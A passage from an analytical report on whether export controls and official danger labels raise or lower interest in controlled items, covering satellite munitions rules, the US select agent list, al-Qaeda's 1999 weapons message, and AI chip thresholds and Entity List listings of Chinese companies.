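| All satellite manufacturing revenue (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
| Commercial communications satellites launched (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| The same, geostationary satellites only (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing (The Space Review) | 83% | 50% |
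| Commercial satellites (Aerospace Industries Association) | 73% | 27% |

The third row is the most informative because of the boom and bust in satellite telephone networks. In the late 1990s, American manufacturers built large numbers of satellites for new low-orbit networks such as Iridium and Globalstar. Each network needed dozens of satellites at once and then none for years, and Iridium and Globalstar soon went bankrupt for lack of customers. The boom raised the American share before the rule changed, and its end would have lowered that share even if the rule had not changed. The market for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, was steadier. When only those satellites are counted, the American share of launches fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19.

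Timing further weakens the case against the controls. The American share of geostationary launches had already dropped to 66% in 1999–2001. A satellite takes several years to get from order to launch, so customers must have ordered many of the satellites launched in those years before March 1999. Up to six of the ten points may therefore have had nothing to do with the new rule. The munitions list also covered satellites in 1994 and 1995, when American companies dominated the market. Munitions status evidently did not drive customers away by itself, though it probably mattered more once European satellites were a serious alternative.

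A smaller world market, on the other hand, explains very little of the lost revenue. World satellite manufacturing revenue did slump after 1998, but it averaged $10.4 billion a year in 1996–98 and $10.2 billion in 2002–06. Average American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion between the same periods. If American companies had kept 63% of the later market, they would have earned

0.63 × $10.2 billion ≈ $6.4 billion a year,

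or about $2.2 billion more than they did.

Companies in the survey attributed much less than that to the rules, reporting $2.35 billion in sales lost to ITAR licensing over four years, or about $588 million a year. They had reason to report a high figure because they wanted looser rules, but the figure leaves out contracts that foreign customers never invited them to bid on. Breaking Defense reports that the Aerospace Industries Association estimated the loss from 1999 to 2009 at $21 billion and about 9,000 jobs a year. That is roughly $2 billion a year, close to the whole gap, so the estimate implies that the controls caused virtually all of the decline.

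Another explanation is that European governments invested directly in their manufacturers' commercial products, while American government money went mainly to military and civil agencies' own needs. European companies introduced three new satellite models in the five years before the Air Force study, and American companies introduced none after 1999. Revenue figures also include government satellites, which governments tend to buy from domestic companies. The controls probably caused a good part of American companies' loss of market share, but nobody has convincingly separated their effect from the other causes. Satellite Today (2000), a trade publication, already doubted that anyone could, though it noted that buyers clearly thought American suppliers had become harder to deal with.

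### Satellites without American parts

The rules also applied to foreign products containing American parts. A European manufacturer that used one controlled American component needed American permission to export the finished satellite, and could not expect to get it for a launch on a Chinese rocket. Some manufacturers therefore designed satellites without such parts and sold them as "ITAR-free". These appealed to customers who wanted to avoid US government control, as foreign encryption products had in the 1990s.

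Satellites without American components also gave customers access to cheaper rockets. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes one that the European operator Eutelsat planned to launch on a Chinese Long March rocket in 2010. Chinese launch prices were as much as 40% below those of Western competitors. An American manufacturer quoted in Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) named access to these cheaper launches as the greatest concern about foreign rivals, ahead of anything about the satellites themselves.

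After 1999, according to The Space Review, no Chinese operator chose a satellite that was subject to the American rules. Arabsat, which serves the Arab states, and Telesat of Canada also turned to European suppliers. The Chinese purchases are plainly an effect of denial. Canada, however, is a close ally and could expect to get its licence eventually, so if the rules influenced Telesat, it was through the prospect of delay.

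American companies in the survey said that the European Space Agency had instructed European firms to find non-American sources and had paid for competing products. In one reported case, a year-long study of ITAR's effects led engineers to redesign a star tracker, which works out which way a satellite is pointing, to replace its American components with French ones. About 44% of the American companies that made major components said ITAR-free products had affected them. Some American satellite builders had also begun buying foreign parts, so American suppliers were losing business at home.

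Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, complained in 2010 that the ITAR-free label was attracting scientists and engineers, as well as customers, to Europe. *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes his complaint and re-examines the evidence for it. The label was not always accurate. In 2013 the State Department fined the American company Aeroflex $8 million over exports of electronics, some of which had ended up in supposedly ITAR-free satellites. Thales Alenia Space, the French-Italian company that built the satellites, said it had relied on its suppliers' assurances, and it discontinued the product line.

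The satellite rule sped up the race by making American parts a legal risk. Foreign governments and companies spent money on substitutes to avoid that risk, not because being on the munitions list made satellites seem formidable. In the American market, where buyers needed no licence, 95% of the surveyed companies considered themselves moderately or strongly placed to sell.

### Back to the Commerce Department

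A law signed in January 2013 gave the president back the power to reclassify satellites. Most commercial satellites and their parts returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014, though they still could not be exported to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists 16 critical technologies that stayed on the munitions list.

William Reinsch, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, did not expect removing the controls to recover any of the lost market share, though it should have recovered at least some if the controls had caused the loss. In Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), he called the loss permanent. European companies had by then designed the substitutes and won the customers, and would keep both.

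The years after 2014 are a poor test of that prediction. SpaceX cut the price of American launches and then began building thousands of satellites for its own Starlink network, which distorts the American share much as Iridium did in the 1990s. The best evidence would be a list of competitions for geostationary satellites before 1999, under the munitions rules and after 2014, with the reasons each customer gave for its choice.

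### How the select agent list works

The select agent list names pathogens and toxins that US officials consider a severe threat to people, animals or plants. It grew out of the case of Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, who used forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria by mail in May 1995. No law prohibited Harris from owning the bacteria, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud instead, and he pleaded guilty.

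Congress ordered a list of dangerous biological agents in 1996, and a rule listing 42 of them took effect in April 1997. Officials chose them mainly for their effect on health, how easily they spread and whether treatments existed. At first, only laboratories that sent or received a listed agent had to register. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, attributes the later change in this rule to the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001. Somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and US senators, and 22 people fell ill, five of whom died. When the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that had the same strain, officials could name only those that had shipped or received it since 1997.

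Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession, so laboratories had to register even to keep a listed agent. The FBI checked everyone who would have access to it. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) reports that inspectors visit before a laboratory can start work and again when it renews its registration every three years. By 2016, when roughly 300 organisations were registered, officials had suspended or revoked about ten registrations.

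By 2015 the list had grown to 65 agents, mostly because it now included 21 that threaten only animals or plants, which the first list had left out. The number that threaten people had only risen from 42 to 44, so any surge of interest after 2001 can hardly have come from officials naming many new human diseases.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

Many scientists expected the new laws to damage research. To test this, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that was not on the list, as a control. They counted papers and authors, traced which organisations published together, and excluded work the rules did not affect, such as review articles.

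The number of papers a year rose markedly, and new authors entered the field faster than in the control group. More institutions took part, and they worked together more. A few well-guarded laboratories did not become gatekeepers, though the researchers had thought they might. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), American scientists did not leave in large numbers, and the US Army became much more willing to collaborate. Many of the newcomers soon left, however. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

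US research funding per paper rose sharply. *News Scan* (2010), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the number of papers per million dollars.

| Pathogen | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* research also became more expensive, and the list cannot have caused that. Dividing by its increase gives a fairer estimate of what was peculiar to the listed pathogens:

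- anthrax: (17/3) ÷ (26/17) ≈ 3.7
- Ebola: (14/6) ÷ (26/17) ≈ 1.5.

Scientists in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* attributed the extra cost to paying for guards, cameras and walls, and to reporting precise volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said that clearance for the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010 new staff waited six to nine months before they could begin training in a less dangerous one.

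But the rules are only one possible cause. After the anthrax letters, the National Institutes of Health raised its biodefence research spending from about $50 million in 2001 to around $1.5 billion in 2003. If a field's annual funding rose from $1 million to $20 million and its output from 17 papers to 60, it would publish over three times as much but produce only three papers per million dollars, the same figure as for anthrax. The new biodefence money also paid for vaccines, drugs and animal experiments, which cost more per paper than basic laboratory work. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that they could not match grants to individual papers. Morse, who had helped to design the original list, concluded that nobody could yet say how much of the increase was due to the regulations.

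The evidence on foreign collaboration is also mixed. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited it, but joint papers with foreign scientists became more common for Ebola. Such papers declined only in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria, where controls on those bacteria should have mattered least.

### The list, the letters and the money

Research on listed pathogens grew after 2001, but the list is unlikely to be the reason. Anthrax and Ebola had both been on it since 1997, so if an official danger label had attracted scientists, the growth should have started then. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* finds instead that papers on anthrax vaccines increased markedly after 2000, and suggests the 2001 anthrax letters as a possible cause.

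With other pathogens too, scientists seem to have followed outbreaks, attacks and grants rather than the American list. Sweileh (2017), in *Global research trends of World Health Organization’s top eight emerging pathogens*, examined 8,619 articles and found two peaks, an early one for SARS and a late one for Ebola. SARS caused an international outbreak in 2003 but joined the list only about a decade later. Ebola's peak followed the West African epidemic that began in 2014, long after its listing. Marburg, Lassa and Nipah viruses were also on the list, but interest in them showed no similar jump.

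Official judgements of danger did matter in one indirect way, through research funding. The National Institutes of Health decided what to fund with the help of a separate ranking of bioterrorism threats, which put anthrax, plague, smallpox and viruses like Ebola in the top category. A high ranking attracted money because the government that called these pathogens dangerous was also paying people to study them. That money is enough to explain why laboratories applied for grants, whether or not the ranking also conferred prestige.

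A comparison with other countries could help to separate the effects of the rules from those of the funding. According to Morse, Germany passed no new biosecurity laws after 2001 and relied on its existing safety rules. France adopted strict controls with criminal penalties, as *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* describes. Neither country had a biodefence budget as large as America's. If French anthrax research shrank while German research held steady, the rules would be the likely reason, and funding would seem an even more likely cause of the American growth.

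### Al-Zawahiri's message

Some evidence comes from al-Qaeda, among the people the list was most meant to stop. After the Taliban lost Kabul in late 2001, Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, obtained a computer that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. It contained a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, to its military commander, Mohammed Atef. Al-Zawahiri had been reading about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that, despite the danger of such weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly worrying in public that they were easy to make.

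Al-Zawahiri's message describes the attention hazard, and he acted on it. The two men started a weapons programme the next month, according to *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. The message is better evidence than a public boast because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no reason to flatter or embarrass American officials. President Clinton had in fact given such a warning that January, in a speech on biological and chemical terrorism.

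Al-Zawahiri's explanation still can't be quite literally true. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and the attack made headlines around the world. Anyone planning mass murder in 1999 could have got the idea from that attack, without American speeches. People are also unreliable judges of where their ideas came from. And al-Zawahiri was trying to persuade Atef to take the subject seriously, so the enemy's fear was a good argument to use whether or not it was what first caught his own attention.

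The passage is about public warnings and mentions no official list. The claim that the weapons were simple to produce seems to have impressed al-Zawahiri, and that is different from the claim that they are dangerous. A legal designation that didn't say how easily someone could misuse the item might have drawn less interest, although the message is not enough to show this.

The attention did not bring al-Qaeda much capability either. Its programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the group never carried out a biological attack. Salama and Hansell's *Does Intent Equal Capability?* treats wanting such weapons and being able to make them as separate questions for this reason. The same warnings also helped to build support for vaccines and disease surveillance, so their net effect on safety is unknown. The message survives only because a reporter happened to come across one computer,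 and groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing would have had no reason to write about it.

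## Limits on AI chips and the blacklisting of Chinese AI companies

Since October 2022 the US government has used performance thresholds to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, and it has put many Chinese AI companies on the Entity List. The thresholds prevent Chinese buyers from getting those chips, so most of what followed is a denial effect. The Entity List, by contrast, limits what a company can buy from American suppliers but leaves its customers in China free to buy from it. If an American danger label attracts buyers by itself, the effect should appear in those customers' purchases.

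### How officials rate an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first thresholds. They covered only chips that both had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Transfer speed mattered because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

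The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later, gives the formula for the first test:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Makers' datasheets count each step as two operations, so it is enough to multiply the advertised speed by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second rates 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. Under TPP, half the bits earn half the credit, not two-thirds as under MTOPS.

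Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, had been selling its A100 since 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% over the threshold. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Officials had evidently set the threshold just below the A100's performance.

Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts sales of the two at 790,000, with Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance among the buyers. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which made it famous, on 2,048 H800s.

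Officials closed this gap in October 2023, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, a rough measure of how modern a chip is, calculated as TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Officials worried that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers, but a TPP limit low enough to stop that would also have caught gaming cards and obsolete models.

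Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needs an ordinary licence, which officials normally refuse for China, if it has

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

An exporter to China must apply at least 25 days before shipping chips that fall just below these thresholds. This rule covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

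The A100 has 826 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 4,992/826 ≈ 6.04, and it is slightly over both of the stricter lines. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 814 square millimetres:

- TPP: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- density: 2,368/814 ≈ 2.91.

It missed the 2,400 line by 32 points, and its density was too low for the other test.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links (GB per second) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
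|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet made | Free |

Because the export limits no longer counted link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900-gigabyte-a-second link, along with very fast memory. These made the chip much better at running trained models than one would expect from its total processing performance (TPP).

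Apple boasted in 1999 that its computer exceeded the export limit, but Nvidia designed three products to stay under the limits on AI chips, even though China then supplied only about a fifth to a quarter of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia evidently valued Chinese customers more than any prestige it might gain from American restrictions.

### The run on the RTX 4090

The October 2023 rule also covered a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 4090. The rule applies to gaming products only if their total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, and the 4090's is about 5,285. Exporters had to apply 25 days before shipping the card to China, but the rule did not ban its sale there. However, Nvidia warned in a filing, quoted by the South China Morning Post, that it had no assurance of getting licences, and most buyers took the news to mean a ban.

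The card cost 12,999 yuan when it went on sale in China in October 2022 and around 26,000 on 19 October 2023 (TweakTown, 2023). *Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs Sell Out, Prices Soar* (Zheng and Fan, 2023) reported the same day that the price at Shenzhen's big electronics market had risen 20% in a day to 20,000 yuan, and that some sellers there had run out. Some shops on the website Taobao asked 40,000 to 50,000 yuan, at least three times the launch price. The wide range suggests that sellers were guessing what panicking customers would pay, so these figures are better evidence of alarm than of a settled market price.

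The timing fits a label effect and a denial effect equally well, because the official announcement came weeks before the rule took effect. The buyers' other purchases point more to a denial effect. TechPowerUp (2023) reported that people who couldn't get a 4090 were buying up AMD's best Radeon gaming cards, which were far below the threshold and carried no official warning. They feared a shortage of fast graphics cards and bought what was available. The 4090 had also been on sale for a year, and its speed tests were widely published online, so buyers learned little about its quality from the designation.

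Prices also rose outside China, where buyers faced no restriction. PC Gamer's *RTX 4090s reportedly being stockpiled as China ban looms* attributes this to a rush to get cards into China before the deadline. If so, supply elsewhere fell, and the higher prices are not good evidence for a label effect. The article also says companies that could not get an H100 might use 4090s for AI work, which would be a more lasting source of demand.

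In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, a version of the RTX 4090 for China with 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,707. It cost 12,999 yuan, the same as the original card's launch price.

Larger buyers had stockpiled as well. In the summer of 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba reportedly ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips for China, most of them for delivery in 2024. American officials had expected stockpiling. In the 2023 rule, they defended the first rule's sudden start by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese users stockpile supercomputer parts.

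### Washington reopens sales and Beijing discourages them

The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, which cost Nvidia about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments, and then allowed them again that summer. By then the Chinese government was more reluctant about the sales than the US government was. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. Officials also pressed Chinese companies not to buy the chip. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

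The Chinese government's backdoor warning also officially labelled the chip dangerous, and it lowered demand among Chinese buyers. The label itself may have contributed little to the drop, since Chinese companies have reasons to follow their regulator's wishes whatever they think of the chip.

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) further loosened its export limits. It moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP was under 21,000 and their memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, and gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl, a data-centre contractor, calculated in its blog post *BIS Reverses Course* that the H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and the MI325X about 20,800. The MI325X was therefore just under the new TPP limit, whereas the 2022 threshold had been just below the rating of an existing chip.

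*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Sales to China may not exceed half of equivalent sales in the United States, and sellers must identify remote users. The chips must also pass through an American testing laboratory so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff. Even so, Chinese companies might be able to buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year.

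Beijing reportedly approved imports selectively, sometimes only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips in a "70:30" ratio, and warned companies against buying foreign chips they did not strictly need. Tang and Tran conclude that the opening did not change China's drive to build its own industry. If lack of access had been the only reason for that drive, a million H200s should have weakened it. Better explanations are fear of another refusal, which the reversals of 2025 can only have increased, and an industrial policy that Beijing wanted anyway.

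Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains the rule of 19 November 2026 that restricts this. An exporter now needs a licence for chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That sounds enormous, but

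12,000,000/15,832 ≈ 758,

so about 760 H200s are enough. Data centres already over the line have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced this rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which calls the products "super intelligence (SI) chips". Earlier rules called them "advanced computing" items. The new name makes the same chips sound far more formidable, but it came with a new restriction, so any change in Chinese demand will be hard to attribute to the wording.

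### Money for Chinese chips

The Chinese government has financed its chip industry through a national investment fund, often called the Big Fund, in three stages.

| Year | Capital (billion yuan) | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | No US limit on AI chips |
| 2019 | 204 | The US listing of Huawei |
| 2024 | 344 | The chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023 |

The first stage shows that American chip limits did not start the policy. They may have enlarged it, but chips also became more expensive to develop over the decade, and other governments, including the American one, were raising their subsidies.

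Private demand is easier to date. Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips, went on the Entity List in December 2022. Its revenue fell slightly, from 729 million yuan that year to 709 million in 2023. It then rose to about 1.2 billion yuan in 2024 and 2.9 billion in the first half of 2025, as Nvidia's chips became harder to get and Beijing urged companies to buy Chinese chips. The boom came two years after the listing but only a few months after the shortage. However, Cambricon had lost some of its manufacturing because of the listing, which may have hidden a rise in orders in 2023.

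The largest beneficiary is Huawei, the telecommunications company whose Ascend processors are China's leading AI chips. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them. The system was already handling substantial live traffic on Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (word fragments), half of the replies began within 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens a second for each reply. Most of the input was already in the system's cache, which makes these speeds easier to reach. 钛媒体's Chinese news item *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* adds DeepSeek's estimate that each chip earned 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, and its view that real business had now proved what Chinese computing could do.

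DeepSeek's statement is about running a finished model, which is easier to move to new chips than training one. The released software also supports Nvidia's latest generation of chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe the partnership as an exchange, because Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to demonstrate its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to depend mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. On this account, DeepSeek turned to Huawei because it was short of chips, and American warnings about either company had little influence on that decision.

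### The case that the controls slowed China

Despite more money and more customers, China still does not have as many AI chips as it wants. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about six million. Huawei's main chip of the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Together, these differences mean Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

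They trace much of the gap to a different set of export controls, which stop Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced lithography machines. These machines print the circuits on a chip, and without them SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan. Chinese replacements are unlikely before 2030. Huawei tries to compensate by making bigger chips and connecting thousands of them, but its position is closer to that of the Soviet computer designers than to that of India's C-DAC, which could import its processors.

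The limits on finished chips send customers to Huawei, but the limits on chipmaking machines keep it from serving them all. A country in that position can see investment and enthusiasm surge for years before it gains much computing power.

Satellite pictures give a similar result. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling equipment on the roofs of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and from that how many chips they held. They estimated the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed it. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

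Chinese companies' behaviour supports the same conclusion. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power that China rents abroad in 2026 at about a million H100s. Huawei's whole output for the year is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s, counting each Huawei chip as half an H100. Companies that preferred restricted or patriotic products would be unlikely to rent so much American hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

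CSIS is more cautious about the short run. It estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips of all kinds by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. Despite this gap, one well-supplied Chinese laboratory could still gather enough chips to match the biggest American training runs of the time. The controls would hurt most later, once a single leading model needed millions of chips. CSIS may have overestimated China's supply. It projected 1.9 million Ascend chips for 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI's figures show about 1.5 million sold by March 2026.

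The weakness of this case is that we can't compare it with what would have happened without the controls. Chinese chip-making was already behind before 2022, and some of the four-year gap would exist under free trade. The controls clearly kept Chinese companies from filling the gap with Nvidia's products, so the short-term slowdown is the firmer finding. It is still unknown whether China will have a stronger industry in the 2030s than it would otherwise have had.

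### Huawei and SenseTime on the Entity List

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, alleging violations of its sanctions on Iran. The next day, the head of Huawei's chip division told staff that the "spare tyres" they had spent years developing in case America cut them off would now be used. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was gloomier and predicted that revenue over two years would be $30 billion lower than planned. Other companies also learned from this. *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes 2019 as the moment when many first understood that a chip or an operating system could become an impassable barrier overnight.

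Huawei's phone sales in China are an unusually good test of how the label affects demand, because Chinese customers could still buy the same product in the same shops. New Huawei phones lost Google's apps, which made them unappealing to many Europeans, but phones in China had never come with those apps. In the third quarter of 2019, Huawei shipped 66% more phones in China than a year earlier and took 42% of the market, according to the research firm Canalys. Many observers attributed the growth to patriotic buying.

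Patriotism probably explains part of the growth, but Canalys had already recorded growth of 41% in the first quarter, before the listing. Huawei also moved salespeople and advertising to China as its foreign markets weakened. Any remaining growth is an effect of the label, since these customers could buy a Huawei phone both before and after the listing. But that effect came from sympathy for a national company under attack rather than from a belief that American officials had certified the phones as powerful. A Chinese company that few consumers had heard of could not count on the same reaction.

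The effect also lasted only as long as Huawei had phones to sell. In 2020 the United States stopped foreign factories that used American equipment from making Huawei's chips, and in 2021 the company's revenue fell by 29%.

SenseTime, a Hong Kong-based maker of face-recognition software, went on the list in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It said it was "deeply disappointed" and would work with the authorities to resolve the matter, which suggests it didn't see the listing as good publicity. Its revenue grew by 14% in 2020 and 36% in 2021, then fell by 19% in 2022. Chinese cities were its main customers, and their budgets explain that pattern better than the listing does, since the listing didn't change during those years.

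SenseTime's second designation came on 10 December 2021, when the US Treasury banned Americans from investing in the company as it was about to price its shares for the Hong Kong stock exchange. SenseTime called the accusations behind the ban unfounded, postponed the sale and relaunched it ten days later without American buyers. It raised about $740 million, close to its original goal, but at the bottom of its price range. Investors who had committed in advance, many of them state-backed, took about two-thirds of the shares. The price rose 7% on the first day. Because the money came largely from institutions with a political reason to invest, the sale is weak evidence of what ordinary investors thought of the label.

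### Zhipu and the companies next to it

In January 2025, Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, became the first Chinese language-model start-up on the list. The stated reason was that its AI research helped modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu called the decision baseless and said the listing would have no substantial effect on its business because it controlled all the core technology of its models.

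The claim was plausible, because the chip thresholds already barred Zhipu from buying Nvidia's best products. That also makes Zhipu a better test of the label's effect than Huawei, which lost a great deal of access when it was listed. In March 2025, investment funds linked to three Chinese cities put a total of 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu. This may not have been a response to the listing, since the company had already raised 3 billion yuan in December 2024, the month before it was listed. Revenue was also growing quickly by then, and in 2024 it was two and a half times the previous year's. In the first half of 2025 it reached 191 million yuan, up from 45 million a year earlier.

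Two pairs of share offerings allow a rough comparison between listed companies and similar ones that were not on the list.

| Company | Business | On the Entity List? | First trading day | Rise on that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | AI and graphics chips | Yes, since October 2023 | 5 December 2025 | About 425% |
| MetaX | AI and graphics chips | No | 17 December 2025 | About 690% |
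| Zhipu | Language models | Yes, since January 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 13% |
| MiniMax | Language models | No | 9 January 2026 | 109% |

In both pairs, the company that was not on the Entity List rose more. First-day rises depend heavily on how low the sellers set the price, and MiniMax had popular consumer apps abroad, which Zhipu lacked. Four companies are too few to settle whether investors valued a place on the Entity List as a sign of importance, but these results count against it. The huge gains for both chip makers suggest instead that investors were betting on a market from which Nvidia had largely disappeared.

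### Patents, research spending and share prices

Huawei's accounts illustrate why research spending is a poor measure of success. Between 2019 and 2022 its revenue fell by a quarter while its research budget rose by 23%, from about 132 billion to 162 billion yuan. Ren Zhengfei, the company's founder, said in 2023 that it had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards. Much of this work replaced things Huawei used to buy, so looking only at spending would make the blacklisting seem like a boost to innovation.

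Studies of patents disagree. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared Chinese companies before and after American restrictions and found that they produced fewer and lower-quality patents afterwards, mainly because they worked less with inventors in the United States. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, by Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), measured how far the two countries' inventors had stopped building on each other's work in each field of technology. Greater separation was associated with more Chinese patents, but also with lower productivity and valuations for Chinese companies. The results are easier to reconcile if many of the extra patents covered substitutes for foreign technology, which take effort to invent but leave a company no better off.

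*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields that American policy restricted with those it did not. In the restricted fields, American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12 to 40%, depending on the statistical model, while Chinese and other foreign inventors did not file significantly less in China. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40%, and the study suggests that a shrinking American market also weakened Chinese companies' incentive to patent in other countries. These wide ranges leave the size of the effect uncertain, and because the study looks at whole fields, it cannot separate blacklisted companies from other companies in the same field.

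That separation is difficult in any case. American officials tend to list companies that are growing stronger, so a listed company might outperform its rivals afterwards even if the listing hurt it. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers who were not on any list. A study that uses those customers as its comparison group will therefore underestimate the damage. The suppliers' own shares fell by about 2.5% relative to the market when the government restricted one of their customers, a combined loss of some $130 billion, and their profits and employment later declined.

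## Legal thresholds for AI models based on training computation

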